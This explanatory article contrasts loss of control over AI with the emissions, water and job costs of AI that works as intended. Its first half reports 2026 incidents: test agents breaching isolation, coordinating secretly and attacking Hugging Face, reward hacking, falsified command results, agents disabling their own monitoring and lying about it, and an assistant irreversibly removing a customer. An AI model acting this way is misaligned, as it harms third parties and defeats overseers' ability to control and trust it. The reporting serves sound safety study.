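# Loss of control over AI systems and the social and ecological costs of deploying them

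## The two kinds of concern and how they came to be separated

Loss of control and deployment costs are two kinds of harm that researchers, campaigners and lawmakers associate with artificial intelligence (AI). Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Deployment costs are the social and ecological harms of building and using AI systems that work as intended, such as emissions, water use and lost jobs.

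Two simplified cases show the difference. In the first, a company sets an AI program to probe its own network for security holes and tells it to leave a supplier's computers alone. The program gets stuck, finds a working password for the supplier's system, and uses it to log in. In the second, a company runs its AI programs in a data centre that gets its electricity from a gas-fired power station. The servers run as planned and the operators follow the rules, but the station emits carbon dioxide for as long as the centre draws power.

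Events in the summer of 2026 came close to the first case. Several models that the AI company OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was that the models searched online for solutions to the test. The isolation controls and the task, which had a different target, set the boundary they crossed. One model wrote in its reasoning that the user "asks exploit target, not external HF". UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, also found in its own tests that a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one cybersecurity challenge. The prompt had named some systems as out of scope, but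 by OpenAI's account nobody had told the models explicitly how they could and could not use the internet.

Headlines such as ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) described the Hugging Face case in strong terms. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Surrey, who rejected the word "rogue" because people had asked the system to do something and it did it by cheating. In both incidents people eventually noticed the activity and stepped in to stop it, so neither was a loss of control in the strict sense, though some authors also use the phrase for smaller and temporary failures. A more modest term, departure from instructions, covers any case where a system does something that its developer's or user's instructions excluded, however large or small the harm.

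A few other terms recur in both literatures. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers general-purpose AI, which means models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as generating text, images or audio. An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by taking its own actions, such as running commands or browsing the web. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and misalignment is the failure of that work. Misuse is when a person deliberately uses an AI system to do damage. The gas-fired data centre produces what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people who took no part in the decision that caused it. It involves neither misalignment nor misuse.

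### From the control problem to the study of accidents

The worry about control is older than today's AI systems, but its best-known modern statement is *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book uses the name "control problem" for the question of how people could keep a machine far more intelligent than themselves from acting against their interests. In outline, Bostrom argues that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very able machine could have almost any goal, even a trivial one like making paperclips. Staying switched on, keeping its goal unchanged and acquiring resources would help it achieve nearly any goal, so a machine able enough to work this out would have reason to resist correction, even without malice. And since designers cannot easily write down everything people care about, a very competent machine could do enormous harm by pursuing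 a goal that is only slightly wrong.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, came to a similar worry from inside the field. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he traced the problem to the standard way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. He proposed machines that stay uncertain about what people want, and so have a reason to ask and to let people switch them off.

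In the mid-2010s, people argued more about how far ahead to look than about safety versus ethics. In 2015, thousands of researchers and others signed an open letter on making AI robust and beneficial. The accompanying research agenda, co-written by Russell, covered legal questions and effects on employment alongside the control of AI systems. Others wanted to leave out the distant questions. In *Transcript*, the text of a podcast for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Conn (2016) described watching all four White House symposia on AI research that summer and noticing how often researchers insisted that talks deal only with short-term issues.

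*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, offered a way to avoid that quarrel. It kept the control problem's idea of a wrongly specified objective but left out superintelligence. It argued that accidents can be studied without extreme scenarios, which can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". It described an accident as a situation in which a designer had an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, but the system built and deployed for it "produced harmful and unexpected results".

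They then sorted accidents by where in the design process things go wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as the example. First, the designer may write down the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for cleaning may knock over a vase because that is quicker, or disable its vision so that it finds no messes. Second, the designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw away stray sweet wrappers but keep stray phones, and it cannot ask about every object. Third, the objective may be right but the robot may learn poorly, as when it uses harsh chemicals in an office because they worked on a factory floor.

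The introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" states, "We strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy," before turning to another class of problem. The paper leaves fairness, privacy and the economic consequences of AI outside its scope, more as a division of labour than as a judgement of importance. It also separates itself from what it calls the "futurist community", including Bostrom's institute at Oxford, whose work it describes as not having focused much on modern machine learning. Near the end, under "Related Problems in Safety", it returns to privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy, and says that work on these is urgent and likely to intersect with its own. Neither the introduction nor this later section lists the electricity that machine learning uses, and the paper uses an agent's "environment" to mean the surroundings the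 agent acts on, such as a room.

The definition still excluded harms that operators expected. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), the company's short announcement of the paper, described the paper's subject as ensuring that machine learning systems "operate as intended". The gas-fired data centre meets that standard. Its operators expected its harmful emissions, so the emissions do not count as an accident, however large they become.

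One passage in the paper connects the two kinds of concern. Amodei and colleagues explained that people really care about avoiding negative externalities, and that avoiding side effects is a stand-in for this. If everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to prevent it. They had in mind an agent whose objective leaves out the interests of others, much as an economist would say the power station's objective leaves out those of its neighbours. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later re-examined the accident definition by matching three of the original problems with real deployments and looking for aspects of each that the technical categories miss.

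### Costs that do not depend on a fault

The fullest early case against large language models on grounds of cost came from outside this line of work. Between 2018 and 2021, developers rapidly enlarged language models, which are systems trained to predict text. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, presented at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked how big is too big. They objected to the energy and money that large models consume, the biases in training data too large for anyone to document, the research effort that went into scale at the expense of other approaches, and the readiness of readers to find meaning in synthetic text. At the scale they were discussing, they wrote, "the first consideration should be the environmental cost".

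Their evidence came largely from an earlier study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, which estimated that one training procedure, including an automatic search for the best network design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person, by the figure they used, is responsible for about 5 tonnes a year. With the same kind of search, a gain of 0.1 points on a standard measure of translation quality cost about $150,000 in computing. David Patterson and colleagues at Google calculated soon afterwards that the search had emitted many times less than 284 tonnes. This correction weakens the example more than the original argument, which was about a trend. The computing used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years, while most of the leading-conference papers cited in support of the argument reported gains in accuracy and none made efficiency a main contribution.

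Bender and colleagues' argument was distinctive in its concern with who bears the environmental harm. They asked whether it was fair for residents of the Maldives, which may be largely under water by 2100, or the 800,000 people affected by floods in Sudan, to bear the harm from ever larger English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic. They did not think buying renewable power resolved the problem, since a data centre that uses green electricity leaves less of it for other uses. They recommended that researchers first weigh environmental harm and financial cost, report both, and evaluate work by the resources it consumes. Unlike their objections about bias and misleading text, this objection would apply even to a model with flawless output.

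Later in 2021, a group led from the AI company DeepMind included such costs in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which classified 21 risks into six areas: discrimination and toxicity, information hazards such as leaks of private data, misinformation, malicious uses, harms from human-computer interaction, and "automation, access, and environmental harms". The sixth area contains four risks: the environmental harm of operating the models, greater inequality and worse jobs, damage to creative economies, and unequal access to the benefits.

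"Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models" classified each risk as observed or anticipated, and it counted environmental harm as observed. It covered mainly the operation of models rather than their training. It noted that everyday use may well consume more energy in total than training does, and that Amazon's cloud business had put such use at 90% of its demand for machine learning. Where the power comes from fossil fuels, running a model supports an industry known to cause grave environmental damage, which is the general form of the data-centre case. The paper described this area of risk as harder to handle than the other five because its harms are more indirect and depend on commercial and social conditions that can't be determined from the model itself. Forecasts are therefore uncertain, but the paper treated the harms as no less pressing.

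Weidinger and colleagues excluded risks that depend on superintelligence, and more broadly any that they expected to require capabilities several years away. They referred readers to the literature on existential risk and AI safety for these. Five years earlier, Amodei and colleagues had left economic effects to other researchers. Each group treated the other's subject as legitimate work for someone else.

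### Why the labels do not fit

By then the two bodies of work had names. "AI safety" usually refers to a research community centred on failures and dangerous capabilities of AI systems, and "AI ethics" to one centred on injustice and present harms. The communities overlap, and they have quarrelled over attention and funding. Their names correspond poorly to the distinction between loss of control and deployment costs, as a comparison of three influential documents shows.

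| Harm | Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Bengio and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System acts against its designers' intent | Main subject | Touched on; distant capabilities excluded | Covered under malfunctions, including loss of control |
| Discrimination | Set aside as a related problem | First of six areas | Bias dropped after the 2025 edition |
| Lost or worse jobs | Set aside under "policy" | Sixth area | Covered as a systemic risk, here meaning harm from widespread deployment |
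| Energy use and emissions | Absent from the list of related problems | Sixth area | Environmental impacts dropped after the 2025 edition |
| Misuse | Set aside as "abuse" | Fourth area | Covered as malicious use |

Bengio and colleagues' AI safety report covers jobs, and its previous edition covered the environment. They say they dropped the environment to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and to complement assessments with a broader remit, including the work of a United Nations panel.

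Some individual harms also appear under both labels. Weidinger and colleagues treat offensive output from a language model as an ethics topic, under the name toxic language, while *Concrete Problems* uses it as an example of a system that is confident but wrong on unfamiliar input. Weidinger and colleagues also cite an experiment in which two AI agents, negotiating in ordinary language, learned to deceive each other although no one had designed them to. Most safety researchers would say that finding belongs to their field. Discrimination, probably the central topic of AI ethics, fits neither of the two kinds of harm well. No one has lost control of a hiring model that marks down women, and its owner would rarely say that it works as intended.

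Later cataloguers have had to bring the two kinds of concern back together. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks from 43 earlier frameworks, started from DeepMind's classification. According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), the repository's makers found that they needed a seventh category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The boundaries between categories were still unclear. When Rao and colleagues used a language model to re-sort the repository's entries, its labels matched the human coders' 83% of the time. One of the disputed entries was the risk from "an ideal system if used for a purpose unintended by its creators". The repository lists it under system safety, while the language model classified it as malicious use, and there are reasonable arguments for both.

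The breadth of "AI safety" bothered some of the people who had first used the term. Once it could cover a chatbot's manners as well as humanity's survival, those who cared mainly about survival wanted their own term. Andrew Critch and David Krueger used "existential safety" in 2020. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligent AI since the early 2000s, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz have used "AI notkilleveryoneism", a blunter, joking name that is hard to apply to anything else. But these names describe an outcome, not how it comes about. Someone could threaten human survival by engineering a pandemic with an AI that obeyed every instruction, while an agent that entered a supplier's network without authorization would be out of control but threaten nobody's life.

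## How an AI system comes to act outside its instructions

When an AI agent does something its instructions excluded, the cause often lies in earlier steps. People state a goal, training rewards a proxy for that goal, and the system learns behaviour that earns the reward. Its owners then give it tools and permissions. When it later departs from its instructions, the damage grows if nobody notices and stops it in time. Getting any one of these steps right can prevent the harm or limit it.

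### From a stated goal to a learned habit

Instructions to an AI system leave things out. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber security agency, drew attention to an AI assistant that had been booking gym classes for a user. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The user had not explicitly approved this and had probably not thought to forbid it. An expert quoted in Scientific American compared AI systems to the genie in *Aladdin*, whose owner needs to specify each wish exactly. People routinely give one another incomplete instructions without trouble, because the listener fills the gaps sensibly. An incomplete instruction leads to harm only when the omission matters and the system fills it badly.

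How a system fills gaps in its instructions depends largely on its training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another program) scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can score only what it can check. For example, a developer may want software that works, but the grader may check only whether it passes a set of tests. If software can pass the tests without working, the model can score well in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not improve the systems' accuracy.

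A gap between the score and the goal does no damage until a model finds it in training and the grader rewards it. OpenAI found such a case while investigating the Hugging Face attack. An agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it into its answer and earned a high reward, so training strengthened the behaviour. In its written reasoning, the agent had briefly asked whether this was allowed, then moved on: "We just need solve. Fine." In the technical report published with its summary of the incident, OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the tricks it has seen, but that the line between a trick and an acceptable shortcut is hard to draw because developers often want a model to find shortcuts.

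Behaviour learned in training also has to carry over to other settings, and this can fail even when the reward was right. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned a route that happened to end at a coin. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation.

OpenAI suspects that both kinds of failure contributed to the Hugging Face attack. During a training run that fed into the model mainly responsible, agents increasingly probed for hidden files and grading code, and training reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI had also trained some agents to work in teams, and it believes that agents meant to work alone picked up the habit of working together. The link between training and the attack is the least certain part of this account. The increase in probing fits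 OpenAI's explanation, but the company says only that the reinforced cheating "may have contributed". The outside investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training.

### Tools, permissions and the trigger

A model that has learned to cheat can do little harm if it can only return text to someone who checks it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the testing organisation Apollo Research, argue that how far a failure spreads depends largely on three things outside the model: its deployment context, its affordances and its permissions. The deployment context is the job a system does and where it does it. An AI that transcribes archive documents for an army, for example, poses a different risk from one that helps the same army choose targets. Affordances are the resources and openings through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection. Permissions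 are what its owners authorise it to do with those affordances.

They advise giving a system only the affordances and permissions that its task requires. They focus on these outside factors because researchers do not agree on which abilities, or how much of each, would let a system escape control, while an operator can already decide whether to connect it to a bank account.

A failure still needs a trigger, and Stix and colleagues allow for either misalignment or what they call a pure malfunction, a fault with no wrong goal behind it. For example, an AI system running part of an electricity grid might mistake a broken sensor's reading for a dangerous surge and cut off a district to protect the network. If neighbouring systems then reacted to the sudden drop in demand, a whole region could lose power even though every system was pursuing the goal its owners intended. A misaligned system might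 cause the same blackout because it had learned that cutting customers off was the easiest way to keep its overload figures low. In both cases, the system could cause the blackout because it had the authority to disconnect a district.

Solving the alignment problem would therefore not remove the danger, since nobody can guarantee that a complex system will never break. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the same work, describes a "state of vulnerability" in which at least one advanced system has enough ability, access and authority for a single trigger to cause a disaster. People may create this state by giving a system access, which competition between developers encourages, or a system may extend its own access by exploiting weaknesses.

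Operators should be able to regain control of a broken machine by switching it off, since it does not hide or fight back, whereas a misaligned system might work against them. But even when a system is switched off, the harm it started can continue. Stix and colleagues give the example of an AI system that escalates a military conflict until two sides are bombing each other, and switching off the system would not end that war. Such cases remain hypothetical. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, agents pursued a score or a task by means that nobody wanted, which is closer to misalignment than to a broken sensor.

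The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of how much safeguards affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full hacking ability, so it ran them without the standing instructions and automatic checks that accompany its public products. It later repeated the exercise with the public set-up and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had also not given these agents permission to use the open internet, but they reached it through flaws in an internal service they were allowed to use, which shows that limits on permissions depend on the software that enforces them.

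### The departure itself

OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, which requires an agent to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of what happened. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed on the questions and dates with them and could redact confidential details. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

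The instructions clearly required an agent to use the specified weakness, and any other approach would fail. For an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs, however, nobody could succeed that way. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the attack. An agent with such a task could give up or break the rules, and OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up.

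About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation began leaving one another messages, and together they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden codes without completing the tasks. They carried on for days because they had read about the test online and concluded that a scorer would review the record of their actions and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI names the search for solutions as a primary driver, whereas Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check the agents were worried about, so the attack did not improve their scores.

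Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack fell outside their task, so ignorance of the limits does not explain why agents joined it. One held back until another agent posted the word "GO", which it took for authorisation. Others refused, including one that wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

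These agents disobeyed an instruction, whereas the gym assistant followed the letter of a request in a way that went against its purpose. An assistant that books Tuesday when the user said Thursday has done neither; it has made an ordinary error. Disobedience is always a departure from instructions, but exploiting a loophole is one only if the instructions include what the person plainly meant, and people can disagree about how much that covers. Booking errors should become rarer as systems improve, but Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit flaws in the feedback they receive.

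OpenAI had asked the models in the July attack to hack something and had switched off the usual safeguards, but an incident in Australia makes it harder to attribute the attack to that setting. *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026) reported that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent working on a health research task accessed data on a portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files, and *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) added that three other government systems were potentially compromised. The published details do not establish whether the agent broke an express rule or pursued its research past a limit that nobody had spelled out.

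By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, a commentary by an engineer who spent decades verifying chips and self-driving cars, discusses a July report about a model built for long tasks that misbehaved during internal use at OpenAI.

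Other developers have similar problems. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model took 17 unsanctioned actions in the British AI Security Institute's tests, according to AAP's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. One agent in those tests used fake identities. The institute did not say whose model the agent used, but Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI thought it was Anthropic's and said it had apparently been aware that it was targeting a real person. Anthropic said it was investigating and seeking more details.

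### Noticing and correcting

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked out an internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The people leading the response had not understood what the messages meant, and OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had set up a new board.

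Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its security system uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face went public on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. On 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had since identified.

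Better monitoring might have shortened the incident. OpenAI has software that scans its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate was made in hindsight, and it assumes that someone would have acted on the alert, though nobody had done so effectively in June.

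Monitoring of this kind also depends on models recording their actions honestly. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the outside investigators examined contained command results that the agents had falsified. All the examples they found were small trials in which the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The transcripts were too long to read by hand, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its work but could not rule them out.

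In October, OpenAI described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

People outside a company may wait much longer to learn of an incident. The Medicare breach took place in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Emails and texts obtained for Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) point to delays and worries in Canberra as well. When a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, the company confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet; OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI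 said that it had seen the wiki episode as another instance of misalignment it had already documented, and that the industry has no standard for reporting such behaviour. There is an established procedure for security breaches, but an agent that misbehaves on somebody else's website may not trigger it.

### From cheating to lasting loss of control

Recorded incidents show that AI systems sometimes act outside their instructions, but they are little help in estimating how often. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* leaves out tests built to provoke misbehaviour. It lists more than 100 cheating solutions that METR found in models' work and 24 incidents from public documents. METR believes most of the 24 occurred in real use. Twenty-one of them come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies that publish more will look worse in such a list, and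 it cannot be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough for any of this to be the start of a lasting loss of control. For that to happen, they wrote, a system must have the capabilities to undermine control, a tendency to use them that way, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Current systems showed only rudimentary signs of these capabilities, mostly in laboratories, where they typically failed in basic ways or got caught. According to the report, they could not combine several of these capabilities over a long period in the real world. Agents lost track of long tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles.

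Parts of that assessment were soon out of date. Five months later, agents worked for days on a shared project, divided up the labour, found previously unknown security flaws and gained administrator-level access to systems at two companies. In November METR reported that public models could succeed half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The February report had put the limit for reliable performance in coding at tasks of about half an hour, which is a stricter standard, but the difference is still large. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot" and said that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, thought the attack might be the last such warning people get. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem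 is getting harder* (2026), AI laboratories can no longer guarantee that their agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers doubt that better security alone would fix this.

The February report's central judgement is harder to overturn, because it concerned scenarios in which regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The July agents were good at getting into systems, but it is unclear whether they could have stayed there against people determined to remove them. Hugging Face cut off their access, and OpenAI shut the models down within days of understanding what the agents had done. The agents were also pursuing only a passing score, and the investigators' remit did not cover whether they would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

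The behavior did persist in one way. OpenAI had erased the message board in early July, and within days new agents built another. They ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board existed and had already learned the behavior, so it could return without any agent surviving a shutdown. OpenAI could break that cycle by withdrawing the model, which it kept on its own computers. Breaking it would have been much harder if thousands of other people had already downloaded the model.

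## How systems that work as intended impose social and ecological costs

A data centre powered by a gas-fired station causes harm even when the AI systems it runs behave as intended. Its carbon emissions follow from the energy its computers use, an overhead factor for everything else on the site, and the carbon intensity of its electricity. The operator knows all three approximately before the data centre starts operating.

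Emissions = computing energy × overhead factor × carbon intensity

The overhead factor, called power usage effectiveness, is the site's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. A site that used no electricity for cooling or lighting and had no electrical losses would score 1. Carbon intensity is the mass of carbon dioxide a power source emits per kilowatt-hour (kWh) generated.

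Suppose that the computers in an AI data centre draw a steady 100 megawatts (MW) all year. Traditional data centres use 10 to 25 MW, but the largest AI centres can exceed 100, according to the International Energy Agency. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the computers use 876,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). If overhead adds 20%, the whole site uses about 1.05 million MWh. At 0.35 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh, roughly what an efficient gas-fired power station emits, the year's emissions are about 368,000 tonnes. That equals the annual emissions of about 74,000 people at 5 tonnes each, the average that Bender and colleagues used.

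The power source affects these emissions more than the cooling does. Even a building with the minimum overhead factor of 1 would save only a sixth of them, whereas halving the carbon intensity of the electricity would save half. Technology companies buy more renewable power under long-term contracts than any other corporate sector, which helps the climate if the contracts lead to capacity that would not otherwise be built. But developers in the United States have also turned to gas turbines on their own sites because grid connections are slow. These turbines could supply data centres with 15 to 27 gigawatts (GW) by 2030, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

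### How much electricity AI uses

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* estimates that they used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity, after five years of growth at 12% a year. The agency expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity.

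These totals include email, video streaming and everything else that runs in data centres. The agency does not publish a simple figure for AI, but one can be worked out. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, projected that consumption would triple at centres built for AI between 2025 and 2030 and rise by 40% at conventional ones. Only one split of the 2025 total between the two kinds of centre fits both growth rates and the 2030 total.

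| Electricity use | 2025 | 2030, projected |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 950 TWh |
| AI-focused centres (derived) | about 170 TWh | about 510 TWh |
| Conventional centres (derived) | about 315 TWh | about 440 TWh |

The split suggests that AI accounted for roughly a third of data-centre electricity in 2025 and will account for more than half by 2030. These shares are approximate because the split is between types of building, and conventional centres also run some AI. Consumption grew fastest at AI-focused centres, rising by 50% in 2025.

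The IEA expects data-centre emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, or about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity sector. This implies a starting point of about 175 million tonnes, or about 0.36 kg per kWh, close to the figure in the worked example. If AI-focused centres use electricity of average carbon intensity, they account for around 60 million tonnes. The climate news site Carbon Brief used the agency's data for 2024 to estimate that all data centres produced 0.5% of global carbon dioxide emissions.

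Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity but can use a large share of the local supply. The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported that the United States, Europe and China account for about 85% of data-centre consumption. Kauf found that 19 of the 21 large AI centres under construction in the United States were within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

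Ordinary chatbot conversations account for little of this demand. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an expert assessment for Germany's computing society, collected figures from companies and researchers. Google estimated that the median text prompt to its Gemini apps uses 0.24 watt-hours. In an outside benchmark of 30 models, a short query to OpenAI's GPT-4o used an estimated 0.42 watt-hours. OpenAI has reported 2.5 billion ChatGPT prompts a day. Even at 0.42 watt-hours per prompt, they would use about 0.38 TWh a year, a little over a third of what the 100 MW data centre uses.

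Most of the 170 TWh must therefore go to other work, such as training models, generating video, reasoning at length and running agents. In the same benchmark, long prompts to models that reason before answering used more than 33 watt-hours each. The IEA says that the most demanding uses can require hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text. Kauf argued that planned investment makes sense only if such uses, and agents in particular, grow very quickly. If they do not, the 2030 projection is too high.

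### Why the estimates differ

Researchers' estimates of emissions differ partly because of which sources they count. Training BLOOM, a large language model whose makers published unusually full data, caused 24.7 tonnes of emissions, counting only the electricity used for the computation itself. Including the power drawn by idle machines and the manufacture of the hardware raises the figure to 50.5 tonnes.

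Some forecasts also give power while others give energy, which makes them hard to compare. Schön and colleagues report that the consulting firm McKinsey expects data centres to need 171 to 219 GW by 2030. Running at full capacity all year, they would consume about 1,500 to 1,900 TWh, far above the IEA's 950 TWh. Actual consumption is lower because operators add servers gradually and often reserve a bigger grid connection than they need at first. But part of the gap comes from different expectations about growth. McKinsey expects 19% to 22% a year, while the IEA's totals imply about 14%. The IEA thinks shortages of turbines, transformers, grid connections and memory chips make the faster scenarios less likely before 2030.

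Technology companies' emissions totals cover their whole business, so they do not show how much comes from AI. Google's emissions in 2024 were 51% higher than in 2019, and Microsoft had reported a 29% rise since 2020 that it attributed largely to AI infrastructure. The French developer Mistral commissioned a study of a single model, Large 2, which found that training it and running it for 18 months had produced 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that also counts other greenhouse gases. Mistral published the emissions from a typical response but not the energy used, so outsiders cannot recalculate the emissions for a different power supply.

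### Water, chips and waste

Data centres use water directly for cooling and indirectly through the power stations that supply them. Google reports 0.26 millilitres, about five drops, for its median prompt, counting only water used on site. Mistral reports 45 millilitres for a response of 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), counting both direct and indirect use. The models and answers also differ, but a figure that excludes power stations can miss most of the water used. According to one 2023 estimate, training GPT-3, an early large language model, consumed 5.4 million litres of water, of which only 700,000 were used for cooling at the data centre.

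A water-use figure also depends on whether it counts all the water a site withdraws or only what it does not return. The chipmaker TSMC withdrew 105 billion litres in 2022 and discharged 71 billion as wastewater containing toxic contaminants. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it is emitted, but using a litre of water harms the neighbours more in a dry place than in a wet one, so a global total for water use is a poor measure of the harm.

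The emissions formula leaves out emissions from making the equipment. In a study of its own AI chips, called TPUs, Google found that manufacturing and transport emitted 208 to 585 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per chip, depending on the generation. Making the 2024 chip emitted 1.8 times as much as making the 2020 chip, mostly because newer chips need more memory. For Mistral's Large 2, hardware accounted for 11% of total emissions. That share will grow wherever data centres get cleaner electricity, because their electricity supply doesn't affect emissions from chip factories elsewhere.

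AI servers have ecological costs both before and after they are used. They contain aluminium, copper, tin, gold and small amounts of rarer metals. Refining aluminium ore leaves more than a tonne of caustic red mud for each tonne of alumina, the intermediate product. Schön and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI could add between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes of electronic waste in total over the decade to 2030, depending on how fast it grows. The world already throws away about 62 million tonnes a year and formally collects less than a quarter of it.

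### Efficiency and the rebound effect

AI's total energy consumption has risen even though engineers have made each computation far more efficient. The IEA says that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but the number of tasks has grown faster. For example, if energy per task falls to a tenth and people run twelve times as many tasks, total consumption rises by 20%.

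A rebound effect occurs when a gain in efficiency makes something cheaper, people use more of it, and the extra use offsets part of the saving. If the extra use exceeds the saving, total consumption rises. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's consumption of coal.

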